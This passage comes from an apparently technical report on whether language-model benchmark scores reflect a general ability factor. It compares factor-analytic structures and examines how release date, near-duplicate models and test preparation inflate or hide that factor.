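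Rotation affects whether a general factor is visible. Maimon and colleagues used varimax, which keeps the factors uncorrelated and favors a few high loadings on each. In the earlier example, two groups of six benchmarks correlated at 0.9 within each group and 0.7 between them. Before rotation, the first factor accounts for 89% of the common variance. After varimax, two factors account for 50% each, and every benchmark loads at 0.86 on its own group's factor and 0.41 on the other. The general factor no longer appears, even though the correlations are the same. Ilić avoided varimax for this reason. The eight factors Maimon and colleagues found are therefore compatible with a general factor, and a fair comparison with Ilić's result would need a rotation that lets the factors correlate.

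A general factor is easier to detect when the models differ widely in general ability. Suppose four parts of the variance in every test come from general ability and one part is specific to that test, so that the tests correlate at 0.8. In a sample where the standard deviation of general ability is half as large, the general variance falls from four parts to one, and the correlation falls to 0.5. Ilić's sample included very small models that were poor at almost everything. The open models in Maimon and colleagues' sample ranged only from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and just one of the eight factors they found correlated noticeably with size.

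Krakauer divided models by period and analysed their scores on four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards. The 64% figure means little, since random scores for four models on four benchmarks would typically give about 60%.

### How the choice of tests changes the answer

TruthfulQA has related to the factors differently in almost every study. In Ilić's analysis it was the outlier, with a loading of 0.57. In Burnell and colleagues' analysis it was one of the strongest measures of reasoning, alongside arithmetic problems. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) describes an analysis of answers to individual questions that used three factors because that structure was stable and easy to interpret. TruthfulQA questions dominated one factor, GSM8K (school arithmetic) questions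 another, and HellaSwag questions the third. Factors derived from individual questions can largely reproduce the benchmarks the questions came from.

The scores that Ruan and colleagues collected suggest why TruthfulQA is so unstable. Between the Pythia models with 70 million and 12 billion parameters, scores fell from 48% to 33% on TruthfulQA but rose from 27% to 70% on HellaSwag. TruthfulQA will correlate weakly with other tests in a sample with many models like these, but it can correlate strongly with them if the most capable models in the sample also had training that improved their truthfulness.

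*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers 134 models and eight safety benchmarks, and its parallel analysis kept three factors. Scores on two benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests correlated with each other at 0.89. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models avoid refusing harmless requests. Models that refused more of the harmful requests tended to refuse more of the harmless ones too. These benchmarks partly measure what a model is disposed to do, so the results don't refute a general factor of ability. They do show that giving many tests to many language models doesn't always produce a positive manifold, in which all the scores correlate positively.

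The main studies test a narrow part of what AI systems can do, almost entirely through written questions and short text tasks. None has a dedicated set of tests for theory of mind, memory across separate sessions or physical action. *Cost-Efficient Estimation* also uses mostly short tasks and leaves explicit reasoning models out of its main analysis. Maimon and colleagues leave multimodal benchmarks, which combine text with images or other media, to future work. Missing scores partly explain these gaps. Zhu set aside the only benchmark with images because requiring a score on it would have cut the number of model configurations with complete scores from 96 to at most 66.

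Suppose that text benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.8, vision benchmarks also correlate with one another at 0.8, and text benchmarks correlate with vision benchmarks at 0.5.

| Tests in the battery | First component | Second eigenvalue | Factors under Kaiser's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 text | 82% | 0.20 | 1 |
| 10 text, 1 vision | 78% | 0.67 | 1 |
| 10 text, 10 vision | 66% | 3.20 | 2 |

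The models and their abilities are the same in all three rows. With only one vision benchmark, most of the variance distinctive to vision looks specific to that test. A separate vision factor appears only when several tests measure vision. So adding one test of theory of mind or memory to a large text battery would be a poor way to find out whether that ability is separate.

Leaving out a kind of test inflates the first factor only if the omitted tests correlate less strongly with the included tests than the included tests do with one another. If vision and text benchmarks also correlated with each other at 0.8, the first component of all 20 benchmarks would still explain 81% of the variance. We can't determine from the text batteries alone which case is closer to the truth.

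The choice of tests also affects the comparison with people. Ilić contrasts the 85% of variance that a general factor explains in language models with about 40% in humans. But human intelligence tests are designed to mix vocabulary, puzzles, memory and speed, whereas most of Ilić's subtests were exams in different school and university subjects. The tests probably account for some of the difference, but measuring how much would require a battery of AI tests as varied as the human ones.

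## Hierarchical models of ability and how language models fit them

A confirmatory factor analysis, unlike an exploratory one, starts from a structure that specifies which tests load on which factors. A program then estimates the loadings and calculates the correlations that the structure would produce. If these are far from the observed correlations, the structure is wrong. Researchers usually use confirmatory analysis to compare the ways a general factor and group factors could be connected, which the number of factors alone doesn't determine.

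### Five structures

Suppose every test belongs to one group, such as mathematics or coding. In the table, $z_j$ is a language model's standardised score on test $j$, $f_k$ is the ability shared by the tests in group $k$, and $e_j$ is whatever affects only test $j$. The last column gives the correlation between test $i$ in group $k$ and test $j$ in another group, $m$.

| Structure | Equation for a test in group $k$ | Correlation within a group | Correlation between groups |
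|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | $z_j = \ell_j g + e_j$ | $\ell_i \ell_j$ | $\ell_i \ell_j$ |
| Independent factors | $z_j = \lambda_j f_k + e_j$ | $\lambda_i \lambda_j$ | 0 |
| Correlated factors | $z_j = \lambda_j f_k + e_j$ | $\lambda_i \lambda_j$ | $\lambda_i \lambda_j \phi_{km}$ |
| Second-order | $z_j = \lambda_j f_k + e_j$ and $f_k = \gamma_k g + d_k$ | $\lambda_i \lambda_j$ | $\lambda_i \lambda_j \gamma_k \gamma_m$ |
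| Bifactor | $z_j = a_j g + b_j s_k + e_j$ | $a_i a_j + b_i b_j$ | $a_i a_j$ |

The correlated-factors structure gives each pair of group factors its own correlation, $\phi_{km}$, but doesn't explain it. The second-order structure explains these correlations by a general factor, g, that acts on the group factors, which in turn act on the tests. The remainder $d_k$ is the part of a group factor that g doesn't account for. In the bifactor structure, g and a group factor $s_k$ both act directly on each test, and $s_k$ is independent of g and of the other group factors.

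The positive manifold rules out independent factors, because tests from different groups correlate. Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboards nevertheless treat each benchmark as a separate ability, as if the factors were independent.

The other structures differ in how freely they can match the data. Twelve tests in four groups of three have 66 correlations between them. The single-factor structure has 12 parameters to match these correlations, the second-order structure has 16, the correlated-factors structure has 18, and the bifactor structure has 24. With only three groups, the second-order structure can usually match the correlations between the group factors exactly, because it has three values of $\gamma$ for three correlations. Testing whether one general factor explains how the groups are related therefore needs at least four groups.

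### From a second-order structure to a bifactor one

The two hierarchies look different but are closely related. Substituting the second equation of the second-order structure into the first gives

$$z_j = \lambda_j \gamma_k\, g + \lambda_j d_k + e_j$$

This has the same form as the bifactor equation. The Schmid–Leiman conversion, published in 1957, uses this shared form to work out how much of a test's score comes from g and how much comes from the part of its group factor that g doesn't explain.

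Suppose a mathematics test loads 0.8 on a mathematics factor, and that factor loads 0.9 on g. The test's loading on g is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The part of the mathematics factor that g does not explain has a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and so a standard deviation of 0.44, and the test's loading on it is 0.8 × 0.44 = 0.35. Squaring these loadings shows that g accounts for 52% of the test's variance and the rest of the mathematics factor for 12%. Together they account for 64%, the square of 0.8. About four fifths of what this test shares with other mathematics tests is therefore due to g.

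A second mathematics test that loads 0.6 on the same factor would load 0.54 on g and 0.26 on the remainder. For both tests, the loading on g is 2.06 times the loading on the remainder. In a second-order structure, g affects the tests only through the group factor, so this ratio must be the same for every test in the group. This requirement is called the proportionality constraint. The second-order structure is a special case of the bifactor structure, which does not have this constraint.

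A mathematics factor also means something different in a second-order model than in a bifactor model. Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024) explain in *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* that the group factors in a converted hierarchy are residuals, or what remains of each ability after removing the part predicted by g. If a language model is one standard deviation above average on g and its mathematical ability is exactly what g predicts, it scores 0.9 standard deviations above average on the second-order mathematics factor but zero on the bifactor one. A low score on a bifactor group factor therefore doesn't mean that a model is bad at the tests in that group.

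Epoch AI's median correlations, 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, allow a rough estimate of how much g and the group factors contribute. If all the benchmarks had equal loadings, the group factors would correlate with one another at 0.68/0.79 = 0.86. Random measurement error wouldn't change this ratio, because it would lower both medians in the same proportion. Each group factor would load on g at $\sqrt{0.86} = 0.93$. After the conversion, g would account for 68% of a typical benchmark's variance, its group factor for 11%, and causes specific to the benchmark for 21%. These figures are only illustrative, because Epoch AI used rank correlations and each pair of benchmarks covers a different set of models.

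### What each structure predicts

Suppose we want to predict how a language model will do on a new coding test. If there is only one factor, the model's mathematics results are as useful as its results on other coding tests with similar loadings. If the factors are independent, the mathematics results are useless. In the other three structures, mathematics results help, but coding results help more.

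The second-order and bifactor structures differ in whether g can help predict a model's score on a coding test once we know its score on the coding factor. Suppose the coding factor loads 0.9 on g. Model X is one standard deviation above average on g and has a coding remainder of zero. Model Y is average on g but has a coding remainder of 2.06 standard deviations. Both score 0.9 on the coding factor, so the second-order structure predicts the same result for both on any coding test. In a bifactor structure, a coding test could depend mostly on g, with loadings of, for example, 0.8 on g and 0.1 on the coding remainder. The predicted scores would then be 0.80 for X and 0.21 for Y.

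Adding a new group of tests is more informative than adding a single test. Suppose mathematics, coding and knowledge load on g at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and researchers then add several vision tests whose common factor correlates with mathematics at 0.57. The second-order structure implies that vision loads on g at 0.57/0.95 = 0.60, so it should correlate with coding at 0.54 and with knowledge at 0.48. The correlated-factors structure allows any values. If the observed correlations were 0.2 and 0.7, a single general factor would not explain the correlations among these groups.

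If there is only one factor, two models with the same total score have roughly equal g, and any differences between them on individual tests are specific to those tests. With group factors, one model may be better at mathematics and the other at coding, and these differences should carry over to new mathematics and coding tests.

Hardy and colleagues prove that in a bifactor structure, two language models can have identical scores on every benchmark but different values of g. Six benchmarks, for example, give only six scores to determine seven unknowns (g and six group factors). If each benchmark loads 0.72 on g and 0.35 on its own group factor, raising g by half a standard deviation and lowering all six group factors by one standard deviation leaves every score almost unchanged. But the group factors are independent, so a model will rarely be low on all six at once, and its average score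 is still a good guide to g.

Factor analysis describes differences between models but doesn't show what causes them, so predicting the effects of training requires the further assumption that the factors are causes. If they are, then in either hierarchy, code training that affects only the coding factor should raise scores on many coding tests and leave other groups of tests unchanged, because group factors don't influence g. CodeLlama, which did well at programming for its size but poorly on general knowledge, is consistent with this. If code training also improved unrelated tests, then either it also changed g or the hierarchy is wrong about how abilities influence each other.

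### Ability groups borrowed from human psychology

Ilić and Gignac set out to test a second-order structure based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. In March 2024 they downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Less strict filters, which left 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

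They sorted 12 tests into four groups of three:

- Fluid reasoning: HellaSwag, GSM8K and a set of elementary mathematics questions
- Quantitative knowledge: three sets of mathematics questions from MMLU
- Reading and writing: two history exams with long passages to interpret, and Winogrande, in which a model works out which of two things a sentence refers to
- Domain-specific knowledge: MMLU questions on law and ethics, on health, and on miscellaneous subjects

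All 66 correlations were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 and averaging 0.73. But the planned structure failed because the program estimated negative residual variances for two of the four group factors, and a variance can't be negative. Such an estimate usually means that the best fit to the data would require a group factor to correlate with g at more than 1, which can happen when the researcher has grouped the wrong tests together.

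The published correlations suggest that this is what went wrong. The table shows the average correlation between tests in each pair of groups, and the diagonal shows the average within each group.

| | Fluid reasoning | Quantitative | Reading | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 0.55 | | | |
| Quantitative | 0.58 | 0.67 | | |
| Reading | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.91 | |
| Knowledge | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

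The three fluid reasoning tests correlate more strongly with every other group than with one another. Dividing the average correlation between two groups of tests by the geometric mean of their within-group averages gives a rough estimate of the correlation between the two group factors. For fluid reasoning and knowledge, the estimate is $0.74/\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.98} = 1.01$, but a true correlation cannot exceed 1. HellaSwag accounts for most of the problem. It correlates at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two fluid reasoning tests, which are both mathematical, but at 0.95 with Winogrande.

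Reading and domain knowledge are almost indistinguishable in language models, with an estimated correlation of 0.99. Ilić and Gignac cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which the corresponding factors also correlated highly, at 0.91. Quantitative knowledge is easier to tell apart from the other two, correlating at about 0.81 with reading and 0.86 with domain knowledge.

After the planned structure failed, Ilić and Gignac tried simpler ones. A single factor fitted badly, and so did two factors, which correlated at 0.78. They then fitted a bifactor structure with g and one group factor for knowledge and reading combined. They also added direct links between three pairs of tests that had more in common than the factors could explain, such as the two history exams. The comparative fit index was 0.98, which met their standard, but RMSEA, another fit index, was 0.089, slightly worse than their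 limit of 0.08.

The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the total variance, and loadings on it ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. Omega hierarchical was 0.94. Loadings on the knowledge-and-reading factor averaged 0.50, so it typically accounted for about a quarter of the variance in its tests. Ilić and Gignac call the general factor "artificial general ability" because they can't tell whether it reflects intelligence or learned achievement.

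They found the highest loading on g, 0.96, for a set of questions on statistics, algebra and econometrics, and suggest that mathematics may require capacities that help with many other tasks. The result is also partly due to the structure they chose. The mathematics tests had no group factor of their own, so apart from one added link, only g could explain the correlations between them. This would make g more mathematical and leave the group factor to explain much of what is distinctive about knowledge and reading. If they had given the mathematics tests a group factor instead, g would probably have been closer to general knowledge.

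The study provides good evidence of a strong general factor in these tests and some evidence of a group factor beneath it. The evidence for a bifactor structure is much weaker, because Ilić and Gignac chose that structure after seeing the others fail on the same data. They report no second-order structure with better groups, such as mathematics in one group and knowledge and reading in another. They also acknowledge that the battery contained no good test of fluid reasoning, so the results do not show that language models lack it as a separate ability.

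### Six benchmarks, question by question

Hardy and colleagues compared all five structures on a much larger dataset. They analysed 4,287 entries on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, submitted up to March 2025, with almost 88 million answers to individual questions. The six benchmarks were:

- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU
- GPQA, graduate-level questions written by experts
- BBH, a collection of 23 varied tasks that earlier models found difficult
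- MuSR, which requires drawing conclusions from many pieces of information without strict logic
- IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions
- the hardest level of MATH, a set of school mathematics problems

In this analysis, each test was a single question, and the questions were grouped by benchmark. Fitting a structure to more than 20,000 questions at once is impractical, so Hardy and colleagues drew a small sample from each benchmark, fitted every structure to the sampled questions, and repeated this 400 times. They also included a sixth structure, a bifactor model whose group factors can correlate with one another.

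They also ran a permutation control. For each sample, they shuffled the questions between the groups, so that one group might contain two mathematics problems, a history question and an instruction to write in capital letters. They then fitted the structures again. If a structure fits because the benchmarks measure different things, it should fit much worse after the shuffle.

| Structure | Fit index, true groups | Fit index, shuffled groups | Prediction of held-out answers |
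|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| One factor | 0.76 | no groups to shuffle | 0.90 |
| Second-order | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The first two columns of figures give the comparative fit index. The last column gives the probability that a structure ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, for answers left out of the fitting. Guessing would give 0.5.

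Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure because it does well on both measures and is less flexible than the correlated version. No structure reaches the conventional fit-index threshold of 0.95, though that threshold comes from studies with far fewer cases. All the structures underestimate how strongly questions from different benchmarks are related.

Held-out prediction is of limited help in choosing a structure, because independent factors predict as well as the bifactor structure despite fitting the correlations very badly. A structure can predict a model's answers in MATH from its results on other MATH questions, even if the structure is completely wrong about how MATH relates to GPQA. The low figure for correlated factors is also hard to interpret. It is more likely to come from difficulty in estimating the extra parameters than from a flaw in the structure, because the second-order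 structure is a restricted version of the same structure and predicts much better.

The bifactor structure improves on the fit of a single factor by 0.083 when questions are grouped by benchmark and by 0.037 when the groups are shuffled, so only a little over half of its advantage depends on which benchmark a question came from. The correlated bifactor structure fits best, but shuffling the groups removes only 0.017 of its 0.126 advantage, so its good fit comes mostly from its flexibility.

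Benchmarks are an imperfect way to group questions by ability. BBH mixes many kinds of task, and one question can draw on several abilities. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), which presents a method for auditing benchmarks question by question, gives the example of a test of social stereotypes in which a model must also keep track of who is who in a story. Some differences between language models also affect scores on several benchmarks. If certain models often ignore the required answer format, they will fail questions in several benchmarks for that reason, and scores on those questions will correlate more strongly than the abilities being tested would explain.

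This design also limits what the study can show about group factors. For instance, MATH is the only mathematics benchmark, so its factor could reflect mathematical ability, the format of MATH answers or the way the leaderboard scores them. Hardy and colleagues also didn't test whether several benchmarks share a broader reasoning factor.

Benchmarks differ considerably in how much they measure apart from g. In the bifactor structure, the median reliability was 0.85 for g, 0.68 for the IFEval factor and 0.62 for the MATH factor, but only 0.25 to 0.29 for the other four. When each benchmark had an independent factor and nothing was attributed to g, the reliabilities for MMLU-Pro and BBH were 0.69 and 0.62. Most of what these two benchmarks measure consistently is therefore general. Larger samples of questions would raise all these reliabilities, but the IFEval and MATH factors would probably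 remain more reliable than the other four.

### How size and tuning relate to the factors

Hardy and colleagues then estimated how each factor in the bifactor model changes with model size, controlling for the type of training and who submitted the model. The slope is the change in a factor per tenfold increase in parameters. They also calculated a reliability for each slope, $\beta^2/(\beta^2 + \tau^2)$, where $\beta$ is the slope and $\tau^2$ is its variance across samples of questions.

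| Factor | Slope with size | Reliability of slope |
|---|---|---|
| g | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| MATH | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| MuSR | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| BBH | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| IFEval | −0.08 | 0.39 |

A reliability of 0.97 means that the slope for g has a standard deviation of only about 0.18 across samples. For MMLU-Pro the slope is 0.52 and the standard deviation about 0.45, so larger models probably know more than their general ability would predict, but how much more is uncertain. The other slopes are close to zero. Hardy and colleagues describe the MuSR slope as slightly negative, although their table lists it as slightly positive, and with a reliability of 0.07 the sign means little.

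Larger models score higher on both GPQA and BBH because they have higher general ability (g). These slopes show that size doesn't improve GPQA scores beyond the improvement that comes with g.

Ilić and Gignac found a similar contrast. Parameter count correlated at 0.54 with their general factor and at 0.11 with their knowledge-and-reading factor. The second correlation doesn't show that the relationship is curved, with scores rising steeply up to about 10 or 15 billion parameters and then levelling off. These findings fit only loosely with the MMLU-Pro result, where knowledge has the clearest link to size after g. The two studies used different knowledge tests and set up g differently, so there is no strong reason to expect the knowledge factors that remain after accounting for g to be the same.

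Training for instruction following was related to the factors very differently from model size. Models marked as using a chat template, a sign that the developer tuned them for conversation, scored 1.82 higher on the IFEval factor, with a reliability of 0.99, but 0.22 lower on g. They also scored 0.29 higher on the MATH factor, 1.03 lower on the MuSR factor and 0.66 lower on the GPQA factor, though the reliability of the MuSR and GPQA differences was below 0.5. The largest difference was on the IFEval factor, which is closest to what the training targets, but a hierarchy would predict no change in g or the other group factors if the training had acted on that factor alone. These are associations in leaderboard records, not experimental results, and developers who use chat templates may differ from others in other ways.

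Ranking the models by g instead of leaderboard score gave a fairly similar order overall, with a rank correlation of 0.86. About 90% of the models in the top 10% stayed in that group. Only one of the roughly 43 models in the top 1% stayed in that group, compared with 64% of those in the bottom 1%. Leading models tend to have similar total scores, so a modest advantage in a specific ability, such as instruction following, can raise a model many places. The estimates of g also adjusted for each model's size, tuning and contributor, so some of the changes in rank come from those adjustments rather than from removing benchmark-specific abilities.

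### Why fit doesn't decide between the two hierarchies

The bifactor structure fitted the leaderboard data better than the second-order one, with a comparative fit index of 0.84 against 0.80. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* (Cucina and Byle, 2017) reports the same result for human data in more than 90% of 166 comparisons, which used data from 1.7 million people. The median gain in those comparisons was 0.076, compared with 0.04 for the language models.

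Part of the reason is that the second-order structure is a special case of the bifactor structure, so the bifactor structure always fits the correlations at least as well. It can also fit small effects that have nothing to do with ability. Suppose a second-order structure is true, with every test loading 0.8 on its group factor and every group factor loading 0.9 on g. Any two tests in the same group then correlate at 0.64. Now suppose two of the three coding tests use the same unusual answer format, which raises their correlation to 0.74.

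A bifactor structure can match this exactly. It leaves the loadings on g at 0.72 and changes the three coding loadings from 0.35 each to 0.47, 0.47 and 0.26. The second-order structure can't match it, because raising the two tests' loadings on the coding factor would also raise their predicted correlations with mathematics and knowledge, and the actual correlations haven't changed. The bifactor structure therefore fits better, although the second-order one describes the abilities more accurately.

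The same freedom explains much of the good fit with shuffled groups. Every question has a second loading that can absorb anything it shares with the other questions in its group. Some questions in a shuffled group will also come from the same benchmark by chance. If a sample contained five questions from each of six benchmarks, a random group of five would include one or two such pairs on average. As a result, the bifactor structure with shuffled groups (0.80) fitted about as well as the second-order structure with the true groups.

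Indices that penalise extra parameters don't fully solve the problem, because flexibility also depends on how the parameters are arranged. In *On the complexity of item response theory models*, Bonifay and Cai (2017) fitted several structures to 1,000 sets of random data. The bifactor structure tended to fit whatever the data, while a structure with a single ability rarely fitted well, even though it had one more parameter.

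Simulations give different estimates of how often this leads researchers to the wrong answer. Cucina and Byle describe one by Morgan and colleagues with four groups of three tests, the same layout as Ilić and Gignac's. When the true structure was second-order, common fit indices favoured the bifactor structure in 64% to 83% of cases. Kan and colleagues found fewer errors when they simulated 1,000 datasets from a second-order structure based on a standard adult intelligence test. The Bayesian information criterion selected the true structure every time, and a likelihood ratio test wrongly rejected it in 5.9% of cases, close to the 5% expected by chance.

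These results are compatible. Morgan and colleagues picked whichever structure scored better on indices such as the comparative fit index. Researchers designed these indices to judge whether a single structure fits acceptably, and Kan and colleagues warn against using them to choose between two. The information criterion is suited to that choice, but using it could give the right answer every time only because the true structure was one of the options.

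Kan and colleagues also generated data from a network, in which abilities influence one another directly and there is no general factor. Neither hierarchy was correct for these data, but the bifactor structure beat the second-order one every time, even on the criteria that had worked well before. Cucina and Byle argue that a success rate above 90% is too high to be explained by statistical bias. The network simulation suggests another explanation, which is that the truth is usually more complicated than either hierarchy. The bifactor structure would then win nearly always.

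The leaderboard data resemble this last case. Information criteria favoured the bifactor structure there too, but none of the structures fitted well by the usual standard, so the true one was probably not among them. Hardy and colleagues caution that a good fit doesn't show that the factors exist in that form. They add that bifactor analyses of human data tend to exaggerate the general factor, and that nobody has checked whether the same happens with language models.

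A more direct test of the proportionality constraint is to check whether the ratio of g loading to group loading is the same for every test in a group. This requires precise estimates. If a group loading of 0.35 could be off by 0.10 in either direction, a ratio of 2.06 could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.9. Training experiments might be more decisive. If extra training on code affects only the coding factor, then under a second-order structure the coding tests with the highest g loadings should also improve the most, whereas under a bifactor structure a coding test can load heavily on g and barely improve.

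## How release date, model size and near-duplicate models inflate the factor

AI developers release new models every few months, and each generation usually beats the last on nearly every test. A score matrix that mixes generations can therefore yield a strong general factor even if the test scores are only weakly correlated among models of the same age.

### Mixing two generations

Suppose a sample contains equal numbers of models from two generations. Within each generation, mathematics and coding scores both have a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5 points) and correlate at 0.3. Their covariance, the average product of the two scores' distances from their generation's means, is 0.3 × 25 = 7.5. The older generation averages 15 points below the overall mean on both tests, and the newer one averages 15 points above it.

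Pooling the generations adds 15² = 225 to each variance and 15 × 15 = 225 to the covariance:

$$r = \frac{7.5 + 225}{25 + 225} = 0.93$$

Almost all of this correlation comes from the gap between the generations. If the tests were unrelated within each generation, the pooled correlation would still be 0.90. If the tests correlated at −0.3 within each generation, so that models good at mathematics tended to be worse at coding than their contemporaries, the pooled correlation would be 0.87. A mixed sample can therefore show a positive manifold even when there is a trade-off among models of the same age.

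The table shows how the result depends on the gap. The last column assumes five tests that all behave like these two.

| Gap between generations | Pooled correlation | First component of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.30 | 44% |
| 10 points | 0.65 | 72% |
| 20 points | 0.86 | 89% |
| 30 points | 0.93 | 94% |

Real release dates are spread over time, but the arithmetic is similar. If release date accounts for a share $R_1^2$ of the variance on one test and $R_2^2$ on another, and both scores rise with date, then

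$$r = R_1R_2 + r_{12}\sqrt{(1-R_1^2)(1-R_2^2)}$$

where $r_{12}$ is the correlation that remains after removing the trend. In the example, the generation gap accounts for 225/250 = 90% of the variance on each test, so the formula gives 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.93 again. Model size can replace date in this formula, because larger models also tend to score higher on most tests.

### Copies of the same base model

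Many leaderboard entries are modified versions of a few base models. Developers and hobbyists usually make them by fine-tuning, which means training a released model a little further for a purpose such as conversation or coding. These versions inherit most of their abilities from the base model, so treating each as a separate subject is a bit like treating fifty test sessions with one person as fifty people.

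Suppose a leaderboard lists fifty near-duplicates of each of 20 base models, and 90% of the variance in scores lies between base models. The usual formula for clustered samples gives an effective sample size of 1,000/(1 + 49 × 0.9), or about 22 independent models. With 12 benchmarks, parallel analysis, a method for deciding how many factors to keep, would require an eigenvalue of about 1.2 for 1,000 independent models but nearly 3 for 22. An analyst who enters the full 1,000 may therefore keep a factor that reflects only the unusual strengths shared by fifty versions of one base model.

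Copies can also raise or lower the correlations themselves. For the four invented models A to D at the start of the report, mathematics and coding correlated at 0.71. The correlation rises to 0.90 with ten copies each of A and D and one each of B and C, but falls to 0.32 with ten copies each of A and B and one each of C and D. Copying every model the same number of times leaves it at 0.71.

Studies that checked for this problem found no consistent inflation. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results whether they filtered out near-duplicates strictly or loosely. *CogBattery* (2026) tested 54 language models from 23 families on tasks with human reference scores. Its parallel analysis kept two dimensions whether each row of data was a single model or a family average.

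Zhu's data included some base models more than once, at different reasoning settings. Keeping one row per base model cut the data from 96 rows to 89 and raised the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 90.2%. Such a large change from removing seven rows suggests that this share is unstable, and it is weak evidence about the effect of duplicates in general.

Repeated rows can also introduce a new source of differences. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares AI agents on 54 benchmarks. Each agent combines a model with a harness, the software through which the model uses tools and acts. When eight models all used the same harness, the first component explained 73.7% of the variance. Adding other combinations of model and harness, for 16 rows in total, lowered this share to 67.1% and raised the second component's share from about 8% to 10%. The researchers interpret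 the second component as the effect of the harness.

A more direct approach is to adjust for the base model. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) treat the base model as a confounder, a common cause that can make scores correlate. Hardy and colleagues similarly adjust for who submitted each model. Jin and colleagues analyzed more than 1,500 leaderboard models, and after they adjusted for the base model, their results still included a general problem-solving capability, which they distinguish from instruction following and mathematical reasoning.

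### Contamination and training for the test

Benchmark scores also depend on how well a model's training prepared it for the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes contamination, where the training data include the test questions, from "training on the test task", where developers include data relevant to the kind of task a benchmark uses. The paper doesn't treat the second practice as misconduct, but argues that it can make one family of models look better than another that is merely less prepared.

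Preparing models for specific benchmarks and contamination, where models train on the benchmark questions, can both add shared variance. In the earlier example, two tests each had a variance of 25 and their correlation was 0.3. If half the developers prepare their models for both tests, and this adds 10 points to each score, the correlation rises to 0.65, just as it did with a 10-point gap between generations. Contamination can also strengthen the time trend, because benchmark questions spread online after publication and later models are more likely to have trained on them.

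But preparation can also hide a general factor. Suppose a random half of the developers prepare for the mathematics test, and an independently chosen random half prepare for the coding test. Each variance still rises from 25 to 50, but the covariance stays at 7.5, so the correlation falls to 0.15. The effect depends on whether developers who prepare for one benchmark also prepare for the others.

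Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this by giving all their models equal preparation. They fine-tuned 61 open models separately on the training questions of each of 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, then tested the resulting 1,464 models on questions left out of the training.

Equal preparation made the general factor stronger. The first component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% among Qwen models alone. Average agreement between benchmark rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76 on Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. For these models, differences in preparation had therefore reduced the shared variance more than they increased it.

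Zhang and colleagues checked whether the fine-tuning itself had created the agreement, for example by rewarding models that learn quickly from a few examples. They measured how well each model predicted newly written text before any fine-tuning. Among base models without instruction tuning, the ranking on this measure agreed at 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, so the later results largely reflected differences that were already there.

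But the experiment doesn't remove the effect of size. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the first component rose with training compute. The researchers also dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave anomalous results, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. Dropping them may have made the remaining benchmarks look more alike.

### Removing the time trend

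Krakauer estimated how much of the factor comes from release date. He used the 19 models in his matrix that had scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line predicting score from release date and subtracted each model's predicted score from its actual score. He then repeated the principal component analysis on the differences.

Scores rose most slowly on MMLU, by 9 points a year, and fastest on MATH, by 34. The trend accounted for 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA. By the formula above, it would make GSM8K and GPQA correlate at $\sqrt{0.47 \times 0.72} = 0.58$ even if the tests had nothing else in common. With the trend removed, their scores correlated at 0.47, which implies a correlation of 0.76 in the original scores.

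Removing the trend lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations stayed positive and averaged 0.71, and parallel analysis still kept one factor. Krakauer compares the 0.71 with an average of 0.82 in the raw data, but he also gives 0.82 as the average for a different set of eight benchmarks. A first component of 90% implies an average correlation of about 0.87 for these five benchmarks, so the trend had a somewhat larger effect than his comparison suggests.

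Fitting a straight line may also fail to remove the whole effect of release date. Krakauer notes that progress sped up around the middle of 2024. If so, models in the middle of the sample will tend to score below the line on every benchmark, and models at either end above it. These shared deviations would make the adjusted scores correlate, so the 77% could still include some of the effect of date.

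### Did the factor weaken over time?

Comparing models released close together also limits the effect of date. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer presents this drop as the "fall" of the general factor and attributes it to developers specialising in different methods, such as long chains of reasoning.

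The 64% can't support that conclusion, because it rests on only four models. Krakauer also lists a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for the later period, which would suggest a second factor, but that figure is too high. The four eigenvalues must add up to 4 and the first is 2.56, so the second can be at most 1.44. It was probably about 1.41, and the error probably came from dividing by the number of models in one step and by one less in another. Krakauer says that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

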